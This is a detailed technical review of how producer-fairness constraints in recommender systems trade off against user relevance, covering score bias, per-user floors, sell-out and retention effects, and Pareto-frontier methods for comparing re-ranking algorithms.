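Platforms cannot observe relevance, so they estimate it with scores. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, point out that many fairness methods allocate exposure by worthiness and have to use proxy scores for it. Even if a proxy is right on average, ranking by it favors items whose scores happen to be too high. If ten items suit a user equally well, with a true score of 0.80, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.877. If a fairness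 rule replaces that item with another of the ten, chosen without regard to its score, the predicted loss is about 10%, although the real loss is zero. A loss calculated from predicted scores therefore tends to be too large when the model is noisy and the candidates are close in quality.

The errors also probably differ between producers, because models have more data on popular items. Ormosi and Savani, writing about music streaming, explain that items with little interaction data may receive fewer or less suitable recommendations. The higher scores that popular films received on MovieLens would be a bias, as Ekstrand and colleagues use the word, if they differed systematically from what users would think of the films.

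A modest bias in the model's scores could account for most of the relevance lost in the MovieLens bundle. The two swaps lowered the total relevance of the six films by 0.11. The true loss would be only 0.01 if the model underrated films in the less popular group by 0.05 each, and 0.21 if it overrated them by the same amount. We can't tell which is closer from the higher scores of popular films, because popular films may be better. Ormosi and Savani raise the same possibility about popular music. Finding out would require ratings from people who watched the less popular films for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

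Finally, Xu and colleagues define a user's utility as the sum of the predicted scores in the list, which may not match the user's satisfaction. Someone who wants one film for the evening gets most of the value from the best item, and the highest-scored film in the MovieLens example, *The Shawshank Redemption*, is in both bundles. For that person, the swap may have done no harm. The sum can also understate the harm. Ye and colleagues cite behavioural economics research on loss aversion to argue that a poor recommendation frustrates people disproportionately and stays in their memory.

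*Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* describes a study in which 40 people judged personalised music recommendations. Some lists came from methods that correct popularity bias for the sake of artists, and others from methods that correct it for the sake of users. Neither approach reduced satisfaction, although the artist-centred method made the songs less familiar. A study with 40 participants can detect only fairly large differences, so this is weak evidence that correcting popularity bias does not reduce satisfaction. It does suggest that people can be just as satisfied with less familiar songs, and a model trained on past listening may not distinguish familiarity from satisfaction.

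These objections matter less when researchers use predicted scores to compare methods, as they mostly do, because methods that re-rank the same scores work with the same errors. Errors that affect a whole producer group equally can even cancel exactly. Suppose a model underrates all of group B's items by 0.05, and two methods each give B 300 of the 3,000 slots in a session. Each method's total score is 15 points too low, but the difference between them is correct. If the second method gives B 450 slots instead, its total is 22.5 points too low, and the comparison exaggerates its loss of relevance by 7.5 points. Score-based comparisons are therefore most reliable between methods that give each producer group the same exposure.

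Errors in individual scores do not cancel in this way. A method that searches harder for high scores will also find more items whose scores are too high, so part of its measured advantage over a simpler method may come from these errors. The method of Chinta and colleagues has a related problem. It makes its largest adjustments where the click model is least certain, on the grounds that departing from the model's order does the least harm there. A loss of relevance calculated from the model's predictions is also least reliable in those cases.

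### Users below a floor

A small average loss can be a large loss for a few users. Chinta and colleagues make this point about their average loss of 2.6% on simulated data. That average could mean that every user lost 2.6%, or that 13% of users lost 20% and the rest lost nothing. Rio and colleagues leave the effect on individual users to future work.

The method of averaging also affects the result. Suppose one user's quality stays at 0.90 while another's drops from 0.30 to 0.15. The average of their relative qualities, 100% and 50%, is 75%. Dividing the total quality after the change by the total before it gives 87.5%, because the user with higher scores counts for more. Averaging the individual ratios is the safer choice if the platform cares about users it already serves badly.

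Ye and colleagues address the problem by setting a floor φ of 0.95 on each user's NDCG against the original list. Their accuracy violation is the share of users below that floor. The table compares three simpler methods from their experiments on KuaiRand-1K, another set of short-video data. Two models, BPR and NCF, supplied the relevance scores. FairRec guarantees producers a minimum exposure, TFROM improves producers' exposure while spreading the accuracy loss among users, and Prop divides each producer's required exposure across days in proportion to expected traffic.

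| Scoring model | Method | Average NDCG | Users below 0.95 | Producers at their minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | Prop | 0.965 | 18.5% | 95.4% |
| BPR | FairRec | 0.956 | 17.5% | 83.3% |
| NCF | TFROM | 0.943 | 45.9% | 100% |
| NCF | FairRec | 0.943 | 24.1% | 96.0% |

With BPR, Prop has the better average but slightly more users below the floor. With NCF, TFROM and FairRec have almost identical averages, but TFROM leaves nearly twice as many users below 0.95. The comparison is not entirely even, because TFROM brought every producer up to the minimum while FairRec left 4% of them short. Still, the averages don't show the difference between the two methods for users.

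A floor does not distinguish small violations from large ones. If the floor is 0.95, lists with an NDCG of 0.949 and 0.50 both count as violations, while a list with 0.951 does not. Results can therefore change a great deal with φ, and Ye and colleagues tested values from 0.85 to 0.99. Reporting the average gap below the floor, or the quality of the worst-served 5% of users, would show how severe the violations are.

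The measure also counts every visit separately, although the KuaiRand-1K data come from 933 people who used the app many times. A violation rate of 10% could therefore mean that each person gets a poor list on every tenth visit, or that the same tenth of people get one every time. The second case is more serious. *Equity by Design* (2026) notes that some groups of users may be systematically harder to serve, which makes this case plausible. A platform can check for it by calculating each person's violation rate over the whole session and comparing groups of users.

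### Estimating satisfaction from logs

Researchers at the music service Spotify made an early attempt to go beyond relevance scores. In *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018) treated relevance and satisfaction as separate quantities. They used logged data to estimate how satisfied users would have been under different recommendation policies, which let them compare many policies without running a live experiment for each one.

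These estimates are called counterfactual because they concern recommendations that the platform did not make. A standard technique is to reweight the logged outcomes. If the old system had a 10% chance of showing a user a certain playlist and the new policy would have a 50% chance, the user's recorded reaction to that playlist counts five times. The estimate is unbiased if the recorded probabilities are right and the old system had some chance of showing everything that the new policy would show. It becomes very noisy when the two policies differ greatly, because a few reactions then receive most of the total weight.

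The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) summarises the experiment. The data covered 400,000 users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists. A playlist's fairness depended on how widely its artists were spread over different levels of popularity. Very few playlists scored highly on both relevance and fairness. Choosing playlists only for fairness lowered estimated satisfaction by 35% compared with choosing them only for relevance. When the policy combined the two goals, satisfaction did not drop significantly until the weight on fairness exceeded 20%.

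These results partly support the use of relevance scores, since satisfaction generally rose with the weight on relevance. But satisfaction did not drop significantly at low fairness weights, which suggests that a small loss in predicted relevance may have little effect on it. The 20% figure does not transfer to other systems because it is a setting in one formula, and the same weight could shift much more or much less exposure on a platform with different scores. In addition, the fairness goal applied to each playlist separately, whereas an exposure target applies to the total exposure over a session.

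Mehrotra and colleagues also found that users differ in how they respond to less popular artists. Policies that took account of each user's tolerance did better than policies that applied the same balance to everyone. This is another reason to look beyond the average, since one listener can enjoy a playlist that disappoints another.

Later work broadened the range of goals more than it improved how satisfaction is measured. *Mostra* (2022) presents a framework for ordering songs that balances the interests of users, artists and the platform. Xu and colleagues (2023), Ye and colleagues (2024) and Chinta and colleagues (2026) all used model scores to calculate the loss to users. The next steps that Chinta and colleagues list for their method include a live experiment with observed clicks and a report of how the loss is distributed across users.

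## When producer fairness costs relevance and when it does not

Suppose a platform compares every possible set of lists for a session and picks the one with the highest quality. An exposure target rules out some of these sets. As long as the quality function stays the same, the best remaining set can match the previous best but never beat it. If the highest-quality set already meets the target, no relevance is lost. Otherwise, meeting the target reduces relevance.

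The amount of relevance lost to producer fairness depends on which users would see a replacement. Take ten users with one slot each and two producers, A and B. For each user, the gap is the score of A's best item minus the score of B's. Suppose the gaps are −0.30, −0.10, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and the users' ten favourite items have a total score of 8.00. Two users prefer B, so B gets two slots without any fairness target. To give B more slots with the least loss of relevance, the platform starts with the users who prefer A by the smallest gaps.

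| Target for B | Users switched to B | Relevance lost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 2 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.29 | 3.6% |
| 80% | 6 | 0.79 | 9.9% |
| 100% | 8 | 1.69 | 21.1% |

Raising the target from 20% to 40% costs 0.06 points, while raising it from 80% to 100% costs 0.90.

With more than two producers, the platform must also decide whose slots to give away. *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares a fairness constraint to a tax. Sellers pass part of a tax on to buyers, and a recommender passes part of the burden of fairness on to users as lower accuracy. The paper recommends taking exposure from groups with high elasticity, where a small cut helps a poorer group a lot and lowers accuracy only a little. However, its formula for elasticity contains only the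 groups' current shares of relevance and a parameter of the chosen fairness measure, so a platform still needs the score gaps to predict its loss.

The solution with the smallest total loss can also concentrate that loss on a few customers. Barré, El Housni and colleagues (2023), in *Assortment Optimization with Visibility Constraints*, study a seller that must show each product to a minimum number of customers. If the customers are alike and lists can be any length, one optimal plan shows the promoted products to the same customers. A product with a minimum of 10 is shown to the first 10 customers, and one with a minimum of 30 to the first 30. A weak product draws sales away from more profitable ones, but does less additional harm in a list that already contains other weak products.

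### Free fairness and diverse tastes

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, argue that a recommender can be fair to items with almost no loss of relevance when users have different tastes. In their model, the recommender shows each user one item, drawn at random with probabilities it chooses. The user and the item gain the same benefit from a recommendation, such as the probability of a purchase. A user's score is their expected benefit divided by the benefit they would get from their favourite item. An item's score is its expected benefit divided by what it would gain if every user received it.

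The recommender maximises the lowest user score, subject to a rule about the lowest item score:

lowest item score ≥ γ × the highest value that the lowest item score can reach

The parameter γ runs from 0 (no constraint) to 1 (the strictest possible constraint). Without the constraint, all users get their favourites and the lowest user score is 1. The price of fairness is the fraction by which that score drops when γ is 1.

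Suppose each user values one of two items at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. If half the users prefer each item, giving everyone their favourite is also the fairest solution for the items, so fairness doesn't reduce relevance. If all users prefer the same item, full fairness requires the recommender to give each user either item with a probability of 50%. The expected value per user then falls from 0.90 to 0.50, a loss of 44%.

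For two types of user with exactly opposite preferences and any number of items, the paper's main theorem on this point shows that the price of fairness falls as the two types approach equal numbers. It may stay above zero even when the numbers are equal, because an item can be neither type's favourite. Suppose one type values three items at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other values them at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With equal numbers of both types, full fairness requires recommending the middle item to about 47% of users, and the price of fairness is 21%. If all users were of one type, it would be 44%.

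To test this on real data, Greenwood and colleagues built a recommender for computer science papers posted to arXiv in 2020. They estimated benefits from the similarity between a new paper's text and an author's earlier papers. Each run with a diverse population used 200 papers and 500 authors chosen at random. For comparison, they sorted more than 20,000 authors by interest into 41 clusters, averaging about 500 authors each, and ran the recommender within single clusters. The worst-off author lost fairly little up to a γ of about 0.9, after which the loss rose steeply. The loss was larger within clusters, as the theorem predicts.

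Because these results concern the worst-off user, the average percentage loss cannot be larger. The results also appear relevant to exposure targets, where papers gain equally from every appearance, whoever sees them. Diverse tastes still reduced the loss in smaller runs with such targets, using 20 papers and 40 authors. But the experiment measures benefits by text similarity, which explained only about 9% of the variation in whether an author later cited a paper. It is therefore better evidence that diverse tastes reduce the loss than of how large the loss is.

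### Lists of five and ten items

In *Equity by Design*, Seputis, Timans and Verma tested whether producer fairness is still possible without losing relevance when each user receives several items. They treated every item as its own producer and gave all slots equal weight. Their γ is a fraction of the largest number of appearances that the lists can guarantee every item. They used MovieLens data with 943 users and 1,680 films, Amazon reviews with 10,000 users and 10,000 items, and synthetic data with 1,000 users and 1,000 items.

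With one item per user, mean utility barely changed as γ rose. With ten items, it was 15–25% lower at full fairness than without the constraint, depending on the dataset. The paper also reports losses of 10–30% for lists of five or ten items, but the upper end conflicts with its other results. Losses grew with list length, so a 30% loss at five items would imply a loss above 25% at ten. The 15–25% range accompanies the main results and is safer to use.

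The flat curves for one-item lists are weaker evidence than they look, because slots cannot be divided. On the full MovieLens data, 943 slots cannot cover 1,680 films, so the guaranteed minimum is zero at every γ and the constraint has no effect. With equal numbers of users and items, any γ above zero requires each item to appear exactly once, so raising γ further cannot change an exact solution. The informative comparison is between no guarantee and one appearance per item, and there too Seputis and colleagues found almost no loss.

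The utility measure divides the total relevance of a user's list by the relevance of that user's best item. Suppose the best item scores 0.90 and the ten best total 7.20, which gives a utility of 8.0. A fair list with a total of 5.76 has a utility of 6.4, a loss of 20%. In absolute terms the loss is 1.6 times the value of the best item, which is more than a one-item list could lose altogether, so only percentage losses are comparable across list lengths. The measure also gives more weight to users who like many items almost equally, because their utilities are highest.

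Poor optimisation does not seem to explain the loss. In a separate comparison with 500 Amazon users, 500 items and a γ of 0.5, an exact solver reached a normalised utility of 0.95 for ten items and 0.94 for 25. A relaxed linear program and one of two gradient-based methods matched it. These values must be relative to each user's best list of the same length, since utilities relative to the single best item would be far above 1. If so, half-strength fairness reduced utility by only 5–6%, and extending the list from ten items to 25 added little to the loss.

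Seputis and colleagues attribute the greater loss of relevance in longer lists to the lower slots. Each slot after a user's best match holds a less suitable item, and the loss from redistributing exposure adds up over all the slots. But ordinary lists also get weaker towards the bottom, so this doesn't fully explain why the percentage loss grows with list length.

Another reason is that full fairness guarantees each item more appearances when lists are longer. If there are as many users as items, each item must appear once when lists have one item and ten times when they have ten. If only three users are enthusiastic about a film, the recommender can easily show it once to one of them. But if the film must appear ten times, seven of those appearances must go to users who would probably prefer something else.

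Summed relevance can also mislead when people use only the best few items. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) examines this case. In one example, a user has a 70% chance of wanting a romance and a 30% chance of wanting an action film. The values of films in the wanted genre follow an exponential distribution, and other films are worth nothing.

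Among lists of ten films, one with only romances has the highest total expected value, and replacing three of the romances with action films lowers that total by 17%. But if the user will watch only the best film, the mixed list has a 15% higher expected value, because it usually contains something good whichever genre the user wants. A loss as large as the one Seputis and colleagues measured could therefore coexist with a gain for users who want one good item. That gain depends on the promoted producers offering something different, since replacing a romance with a weaker romance from another studio would not help.

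### Sell-outs and departing producers

A fairness target can lower relevance and still help the platform if the relevance scores leave out something important, such as stock. Seputis and colleagues simulated sales in which users bought a recommended item with a probability equal to its relevance score, and each item disappeared once sold. Stricter producer fairness often raised the sell-through rate, the share of items sold, because fewer recommendations went to items that would soon sell out. Moderate constraints, with γ between about 0.3 and 0.6, also raised the total value of sales. But the simulation assigned higher values to less popular producers, so Seputis and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence about revenue.

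A small example shows where the gain in sales comes from. Suppose a site has two second-hand bicycles and ten visitors, each of whom sees one bicycle. A visitor buys bicycle A with a probability of 0.5 and bicycle B with a probability of 0.4. If the site plans to show everyone A, it can expect 1.00 sales. If it plans to show each bicycle to five visitors, total relevance falls by 10% but expected sales rise to 1.89. If it shows A until it sells and then switches to B, it can expect 1.97 sales, so checking stock works better than equalising exposure. Like the first two plans, the allocation in the simulation took no account of sales, which probably explains some of the benefit of fairness. The result is relevant to second-hand goods but not to songs and films, which do not sell out.

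VolunteerMatch, a website where people look for voluntary work, provides real evidence of a similar benefit. Daniela Saban, one of the researchers who redesigned its ranking, points out in Stanford's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026) that if 50 people sign up for an opportunity that needs one person, 49 will be disappointed. Her team moved opportunities down the list after they attracted interest. According to *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm*, about 8% more opportunities received at least one sign-up each week, and the total number of sign-ups did not fall significantly.

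Exposure can also keep producers on a platform. Ben-Porat and Torkan (2023), in *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems*, model producers who leave if they are shown too few times in a period. In one example, there are two bloggers and two kinds of user, who arrive equally often. Each kind values a different blogger and gets nothing from the other. Out of 100 visits per period, the first blogger needs 10 to stay and the second needs 60. If all users see their favourite, the second blogger gets about 50 visits and soon leaves. Half the users then find nothing they value, and the average value of a visit falls from 1 to 0.5. Showing the second blogger in about ten of the visits from users who prefer the first keeps both bloggers and gives an average of 0.9.

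The conclusion reverses if only 10% of users want the second blogger. Keeping both then lowers the average to about 0.5, while letting the second leave gives 0.9. Ben-Porat and Torkan prove that always keeping every producer and never supporting any can both do badly over the long run. A platform that justifies a target by the need to retain producers therefore has to know which ones its users would miss.

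### When the scores are wrong

A constraint cannot raise the total score that the recommender maximises, but it can raise true relevance if the scores are biased. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, consider scores that understate one group by a constant factor. Suppose A's two items have true relevance of 0.80 and 0.60, and B's have 0.78 and 0.70, but the model multiplies B's values by 0.75. B's scores are then 0.585 and 0.525, so A takes both places in a list of two, with a true total of 1.40. Reserving one place for B lowers the measured total by 1.1%, to 1.385, but raises the true total by 13%, to 1.58.

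Celis and colleagues prove that, in their model, whatever the size of the bias, some set of minimum numbers of items from each group restores the best true ranking. The right minimums depend on the true relevance, which the platform does not know. If both groups' true relevance follows the same distribution, giving each group a share proportional to its number of items is right on average. But if B's scores were accurate, the 1.1% loss would be real.

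Relevance scores can also understate how much producer fairness harms recommendations. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies recommendations of places to visit, where a suitable place may be too far away. Suppose a popular place scores 1.00 for everyone, and a little-known place that nobody can reach scores 0.99. Moving 30% of recommendations from the popular place to the little-known one lowers the total score by 0.3%, but it lowers the number of useful recommendations by 30%.

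Producer fairness can also harm new users. If a model estimates their preferences by averaging those of other users with opposite tastes, it predicts that they will like all items about equally. The recommender can then send them the items that nobody else wants with little predicted loss of relevance. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the worst-off user's actual loss can be almost total with the fairness constraint, but is at most half without it. However, when they treated 10% of authors in their arXiv data as unknown, the constraint did not increase the average loss from estimation errors, because that loss was already high.

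Retraining a model can improve fairness and accuracy together. Zhang and colleagues add artificial users to the training data and match them to little-known places that similar people could plausibly visit. On three datasets, they report that exposure became much fairer while accuracy stayed the same or improved. This is consistent with the rule about constraints because the retrained model produces new scores, and because the original lists did not maximise accuracy in predicting where people go.

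### Predicting the cost

A platform can use its existing lists to estimate how much relevance it would lose by meeting a fairness target. The number of missing slots shows how far the constraint binds, and the score gaps show how much relevance would be lost by filling them. The gaps tend to be small when each producer has enough users who like its items best or nearly best. Greenwood and colleagues therefore recommend applying a fairness constraint to the whole population rather than to separate submarkets, where users have more similar tastes. For example, giving a jazz label a tenth of all slots on a music service could reduce relevance less than giving it a tenth of the slots shown to each type of listener.

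The effect of list length depends on how the platform defines the fairness target. If the target is an equal share of appearances for each producer, the number of appearances each one needs grows with the list. Longer lists reduce the loss of relevance when the target is a fixed number of appearances, because the recommender can use the lower slots. Suppose a user's ten best items have scores falling from 0.90 to 0.72 in steps of 0.02, and a promoted item scores 0.70. Showing the promoted item lowers the list's total score by 0.20 if the list has one place and by 0.02 if it has ten.

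The number of users per producer has a similar effect. If ten artists are each guaranteed 20 appearances and each listener gets one song, the guarantees take up 20% of the slots with 1,000 listeners and 2% with 10,000. Equal shares take up every slot, however many listeners there are. Seputis and colleagues illustrate fairness without loss of relevance with 1,000 listeners and ten artists who each reach at least 100 of them. These minimums fill all 1,000 slots, so every listener can get their favourite only if each artist is the favourite of exactly 100 listeners. A larger audience makes it easier to divide the slots equally in whole numbers, but equal shares still reduce relevance when listeners have similar tastes.

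Producer fairness reduces relevance less when a producer has more items, because the recommender can choose the most suitable one for each user. If a producer's items had independent relevance scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest score for a given user would average 0.50 with one item, 0.90 with nine and 0.99 with 99. In real catalogues, each extra item helps less because a producer's items are often alike, and it helps only if it reaches the user's candidate pool.

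Published results disagree partly because some methods enforce fairness more strictly than others. Li, Cheng and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy on three public datasets for their small network that corrects relevance scores. They train it to balance fairness against ranking accuracy, so it can miss the fairness target when meeting it would reduce accuracy, which a hard guarantee does not allow. The 15–25% loss in *Equity by Design* also reflects an unfavourable combination of ten-item lists, one item per producer and the highest minimum the lists allow. A 10% target for a group with hundreds of items could cause a much smaller loss, even in lists of the same length.

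## Comparing methods that trade relevance against fairness

A method that enforces fairness weakly usually keeps more relevance than a strict one, even if it is the worse method. Suppose one method has a relative quality of 98% and an F of 0.65, so its worst-off group misses 35% of its target. Another has a relative quality of 93% and an F of 0.95. The second method may be wasting relevance, or it may lose more only because it comes much closer to the targets. Ranking the two by quality alone would favor the first, even though it leaves its worst-off group much further from its target.

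### Tracing each method's curve

Most methods have a setting, such as a weight or a tolerance, that controls how strongly they favour fairness. Running a method at several values of this setting, with the same sessions and relevance scores each time, produces points that trace its trade-off curve. The points in this table are invented.

| Setting | Method P | Method Q | Method R |
|---|---|---|---|
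| Weak | F 0.70, quality 99% | F 0.75, quality 97% | F 0.65, quality 98% |
| Medium | F 0.80, quality 98% | F 0.85, quality 96% | F 0.75, quality 96% |
| Strong | F 0.90, quality 92% | F 0.95, quality 93% | F 0.85, quality 94% |

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. P's weak and medium results dominate R's weak and medium results, and Q's medium result dominates R's strong one. On these two measures, a platform therefore has no reason to choose R. The results that no other result dominates form the Pareto frontier, which here consists of P's weak and medium results and Q's medium and strong ones.

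The curves of P and Q cross at an F of about 0.83, so P is better below that level and Q is better above it. We estimated this by drawing straight lines between neighbouring points. At an F of 0.80, P keeps about 98% of quality and Q keeps 96.5%. At an F of 0.85, P keeps about 95% and Q keeps 96%. Because these are estimates, a platform that needs an F close to 0.83 should run both methods at more settings around that point.

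A platform whose contract limits the shortfall should compare methods at equal fairness. If the limit is 15%, F must be at least 0.85, and Q's medium setting achieves that with the least loss of quality. A platform that has decided how much relevance it will give up should compare methods at equal quality. If quality must stay at 97%, P reaches an F of about 0.82 and Q only 0.75. For live use, the methods compared should also have equal running time.

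### Weighted sums

Many papers reduce the comparison to one number. In their 2023 paper on the re-ranking method P-MMF, Xu and colleagues use a weighted sum:

W = mean total relevance score of a user's list + λ × lowest ratio of exposure to weight among all providers

A provider's weight is the number of slots it would get in proportion to its catalogue size, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. The weights therefore add up to slightly more than the number of slots, so the lowest ratio stays below 1.

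The paper compares P-MMF with seven other methods on four datasets, using sessions of 256 users, lists of 5, 10 and 20 items, and a λ of 1. P-MMF had the highest W in all twelve settings. It beat the next-best method by 0.6% to 2.0% in eleven of them and by 10.9% in the twelfth, which used five-item lists of computer games from the Steam store.

With a λ of 1, these results depend mainly on relevance. For 20-item lists of Amazon beauty products, P-MMF's W was 18.0, of which the fairness term contributed less than 1. If the worst-off provider's ratio fell from 0.5 to zero, W would drop by 0.5, about as much as if users lost 3% of their relevance. W alone also doesn't show whether a gain, such as the 10.9% rise on Steam from 4.01 to 4.44, came mostly from fairness or relevance.

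The choice of λ can decide which method comes first, and its effect depends on the scale of the quality score. In the invented example, with F as the fairness term and a λ of 1, Q's strong setting comes first if a list of full quality has a total score of 1. It scores 0.93 + 0.95 = 1.88, and P's weak setting scores 1.69. If longer lists raise the total score to 20 while the percentages and λ stay the same, P's weak setting comes first with 19.8 + 0.70 = 20.5, and Q's strong setting scores 19.55.

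A weighted sum can also miss the best choice at every λ. When the total score is 1, Q's medium setting loses to P's medium setting if λ is below 0.4 and to Q's strong setting if λ is above 0.3. These ranges cover every λ, so Q's medium setting never comes first, although it is the best choice for the contract that requires an F of 0.85.

Xu and colleagues also plot NDCG against the lowest ratio for P-MMF and the four strongest competitors. P-MMF's curves lie above the others on all four datasets. This comparison is better evidence than the table of weighted sums because it does not depend on λ.

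### Measures that combine fairness and relevance

Joint measures build relevance into the definition of fairness. One of them, inequity of amortized attention, is the average absolute difference between an item's exposure to a user and its relevance to that user, taken over all users and items. Another, item better-off, is the percentage of items that gain at least 10% more from their exposure to interested users than they would from random rankings. A third, mean max envy, measures how much each item could gain by swapping its exposure with another item's.

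*Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2024) tested the joint measures for individual items on four datasets with four recommendation models. Most of the measures correlated weakly with one another and sometimes gave contradictory results. They also responded less to changes in rank position than ordinary measures of relevance or fairness, and their scores clustered at the low end of the scale.

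The Last.fm data show how this clustering arises. Inequity of amortized attention can in theory range from 0 to 1, but it averages over 2,823 items, nearly all of which are neither relevant to a given user nor in that user's list. A user has about eight relevant items in the test data, and the measure's position weights give the ten slots a total exposure of 5. A list with no relevant items therefore scores only about (8 + 5)/2,823, or 0.0046, while an ideal list scores about 0.001. In *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, all 16 sets of Last.fm recommendations scored 0.004 after rounding, although their NDCG ranged from 0.102 to 0.261. A follow-up study in Rampisela's thesis corrects some faults of the joint measures but lists others as impossible to resolve.

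Joint measures also often favour either relevance or fairness. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, found that the run with the best joint score was also the best run on an ordinary relevance or fairness measure 73% of the time. A platform that relies on one joint measure may therefore optimise mainly relevance or mainly fairness without knowing which.

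### Distance to the Pareto frontier

The 2025 paper proposes measuring how far a recommender is from the best results that the data allow. The method first builds a frontier from the choices that researchers hide from the models for testing. An algorithm starts with the most relevant lists possible, giving each user up to ten of the items they chose. If a user chose more than ten, it uses those with the least exposure so far. If a user chose fewer, it fills the remaining places with the items that have appeared least.

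The algorithm then makes these lists fairer, one swap at a time. It takes the item that appears most often and replaces it in one user's list with an item that has not appeared yet. Once every item has appeared, it uses the one with the fewest appearances. It looks first for a user who chose the new item, and otherwise for one whose list has the popular item near the bottom. After each swap, it records the relevance and fairness of the whole set of lists. It stops when no item appears more than its equal share of times, rounded up, which is seven on Last.fm.

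The second step is to use a parameter α to choose a reference point on the frontier. An α of 0 selects the most relevant end, 1 selects the fairest end, and 0.5 selects the point halfway along the curve's length. The third step is to calculate the straight-line distance from each recommender's pair of scores to the reference point. The recommender with the shortest distance is the best.

Suppose the reference point has a relevance of 0.90 and a fairness of 0.80. One recommender has a relevance of 0.30 and a fairness of 0.80, and another has 0.50 and 0.55. The first has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.525, but it is farther from the reference point, at a distance of 0.60 against 0.47. Straight-line distance squares the gaps before adding them, so one large gap counts for more than two moderate ones.

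Rampisela and colleagues tested the method on six datasets covering music, films, videos, jokes and beauty products. They ran four recommendation models, each without re-ranking and with three re-rankers, which gave 16 runs per dataset. They defined fairness as equal exposure for individual items. They paired each of four relevance measures with each of three fairness measures, which gave 12 comparisons per dataset and 72 in all. The run with the shortest distance was never the best on relevance. It differed from the run with the best average of the two scores in 21 comparisons, or 29%. This happened in seven of the 12 comparisons on Last.fm and in none on the Amazon data.

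Relevance scores were uniformly low in some of these datasets, which makes it hard to see how a method balances the two goals. The robustness study therefore added artificial recommendations. It started with relevant items for every user, then at each step replaced the lists of another tenth of users with irrelevant items. On these recommendations, the best run by distance differed from the best run by the average in 53 of 72 comparisons (74%).

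The disagreement between the average and distance does not establish which score is better. As further evidence, the study found that the average tends to follow the measure with the wider spread, usually fairness, more often than distance does. It also found that adding the two gaps without squaring them ranks recommenders in exactly the same order as the average, wherever the reference point lies, as long as that point is better on both measures. The difference between distance and averaging therefore depends on using straight-line distance as well as on the frontier.

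The study also checked whether the algorithm finds the true frontier. For each dataset, it took 100 samples of two to five users with four or five relevant items between them, and tried every possible set of three-item lists. The algorithm's frontier matched the true one exactly in 588 of 600 samples, and the errors in the other 12 were small. The samples had to be tiny because a full dataset has too many possible lists to check the frontier by trying them all. With 100 items to choose from, there are about 17 trillion possible ten-item lists for a single user.

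The parameter α had little effect on the ranking of recommenders in the video, joke and beauty datasets. The first two have very short frontiers, so moving along them hardly changes the reference point. In the beauty data, the recommenders were about equally poor on relevance, so their ranking depended mostly on fairness. For the other datasets, the study recommends checking how the ranking changes with α before choosing a value.

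### A frontier that no method can reach

The main objection to this method is that its frontier relies on users' choices, which a deployed recommender cannot know in advance. The most relevant lists have an NDCG of 1 by construction, while the best run on Last.fm reached 0.261. Most of that gap exists because people's choices are hard to predict, and no re-ranking method could close it. The short frontiers for videos and jokes suggest that a recommender can be fair with almost no loss of relevance, but only if it already knows what everyone will choose.

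The gap in prediction also changes the balance between the two goals. If a recommender is 0.65 below the reference point on relevance and 0.20 below it on fairness, a small improvement in relevance shortens the distance about three times as much as an equal improvement in fairness, because the distance depends on the squares of these gaps. If the users were easier to predict, the same improvement in relevance would count for less. An α of 0.5 therefore selects the middle of the frontier but does not give the two goals equal influence.

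The method has the advantage of measuring all recommenders against the same reference point, which stays fixed when another method is added to the comparison, unlike a frontier built from the competing methods' own results. The reference point is also achievable on the given data, whereas a perfect score on both measures may not be.

These are good reasons to use the distance for comparing complete recommenders, which differ in how well they predict choices. A re-ranking method can only use the scores it receives, so a frontier built from those scores would be a fairer standard for it. A platform could calculate this frontier by solving a whole past session at once, when all its users are known. Xu and colleagues did this for individual values of λ on 5% of their Yelp data, with 844 users and 813 businesses, because larger problems took too long to solve. If exposure targets are set by group,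 the frontier algorithm would also need different swaps, which move slots from groups above their targets to groups below theirs.

### Curves over many fairness measures

A method can also lead on one fairness measure and trail on another. In their 2025 paper on elasticity, which compares a fairness constraint to a tax, Xu and colleagues evaluate each method on a whole family of measures:

f(t) = sign(1 − t) × (sum of vₖ^(1 − t) over all groups)^(1/t)

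Here vₖ is group k's share of the total relevance score of all recommended items. The sign is +1 when t is below 1 and −1 when it is above 1, and a higher f is fairer. The parameter t, which the paper calls the tax base, controls which groups affect f most. Very negative values make f depend on the group with the largest share, and very large values make it depend on the group with the smallest.

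Suppose one method gives three groups shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, and another gives them 45%, 45% and 10%. With t = −1, the first scores 2.27 and the second 2.41, so the second is fairer because its largest share is smaller. With t = 2, the scores are −3.42 and −3.80, so the first is fairer because its smallest share is larger. An elastic fairness curve, which plots the score f against t, shows both results. On the Steam data, the paper found that P-MMF was good at supporting groups with small shares and CPFair at limiting groups with large ones.

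The paper then reduces the curve to one number by averaging it over values of t from −49 to 51, which discards much of the information. At the two extremes, f approaches 1 divided by the largest share and −1 divided by the smallest share. For the method with shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, these limits are 2.2 and −10. The average therefore depends mostly on the worst-off group, although it is meant to cover many kinds of fairness. The formula also treats equal shares as ideal, so it would need adjusting for unequal exposure targets.

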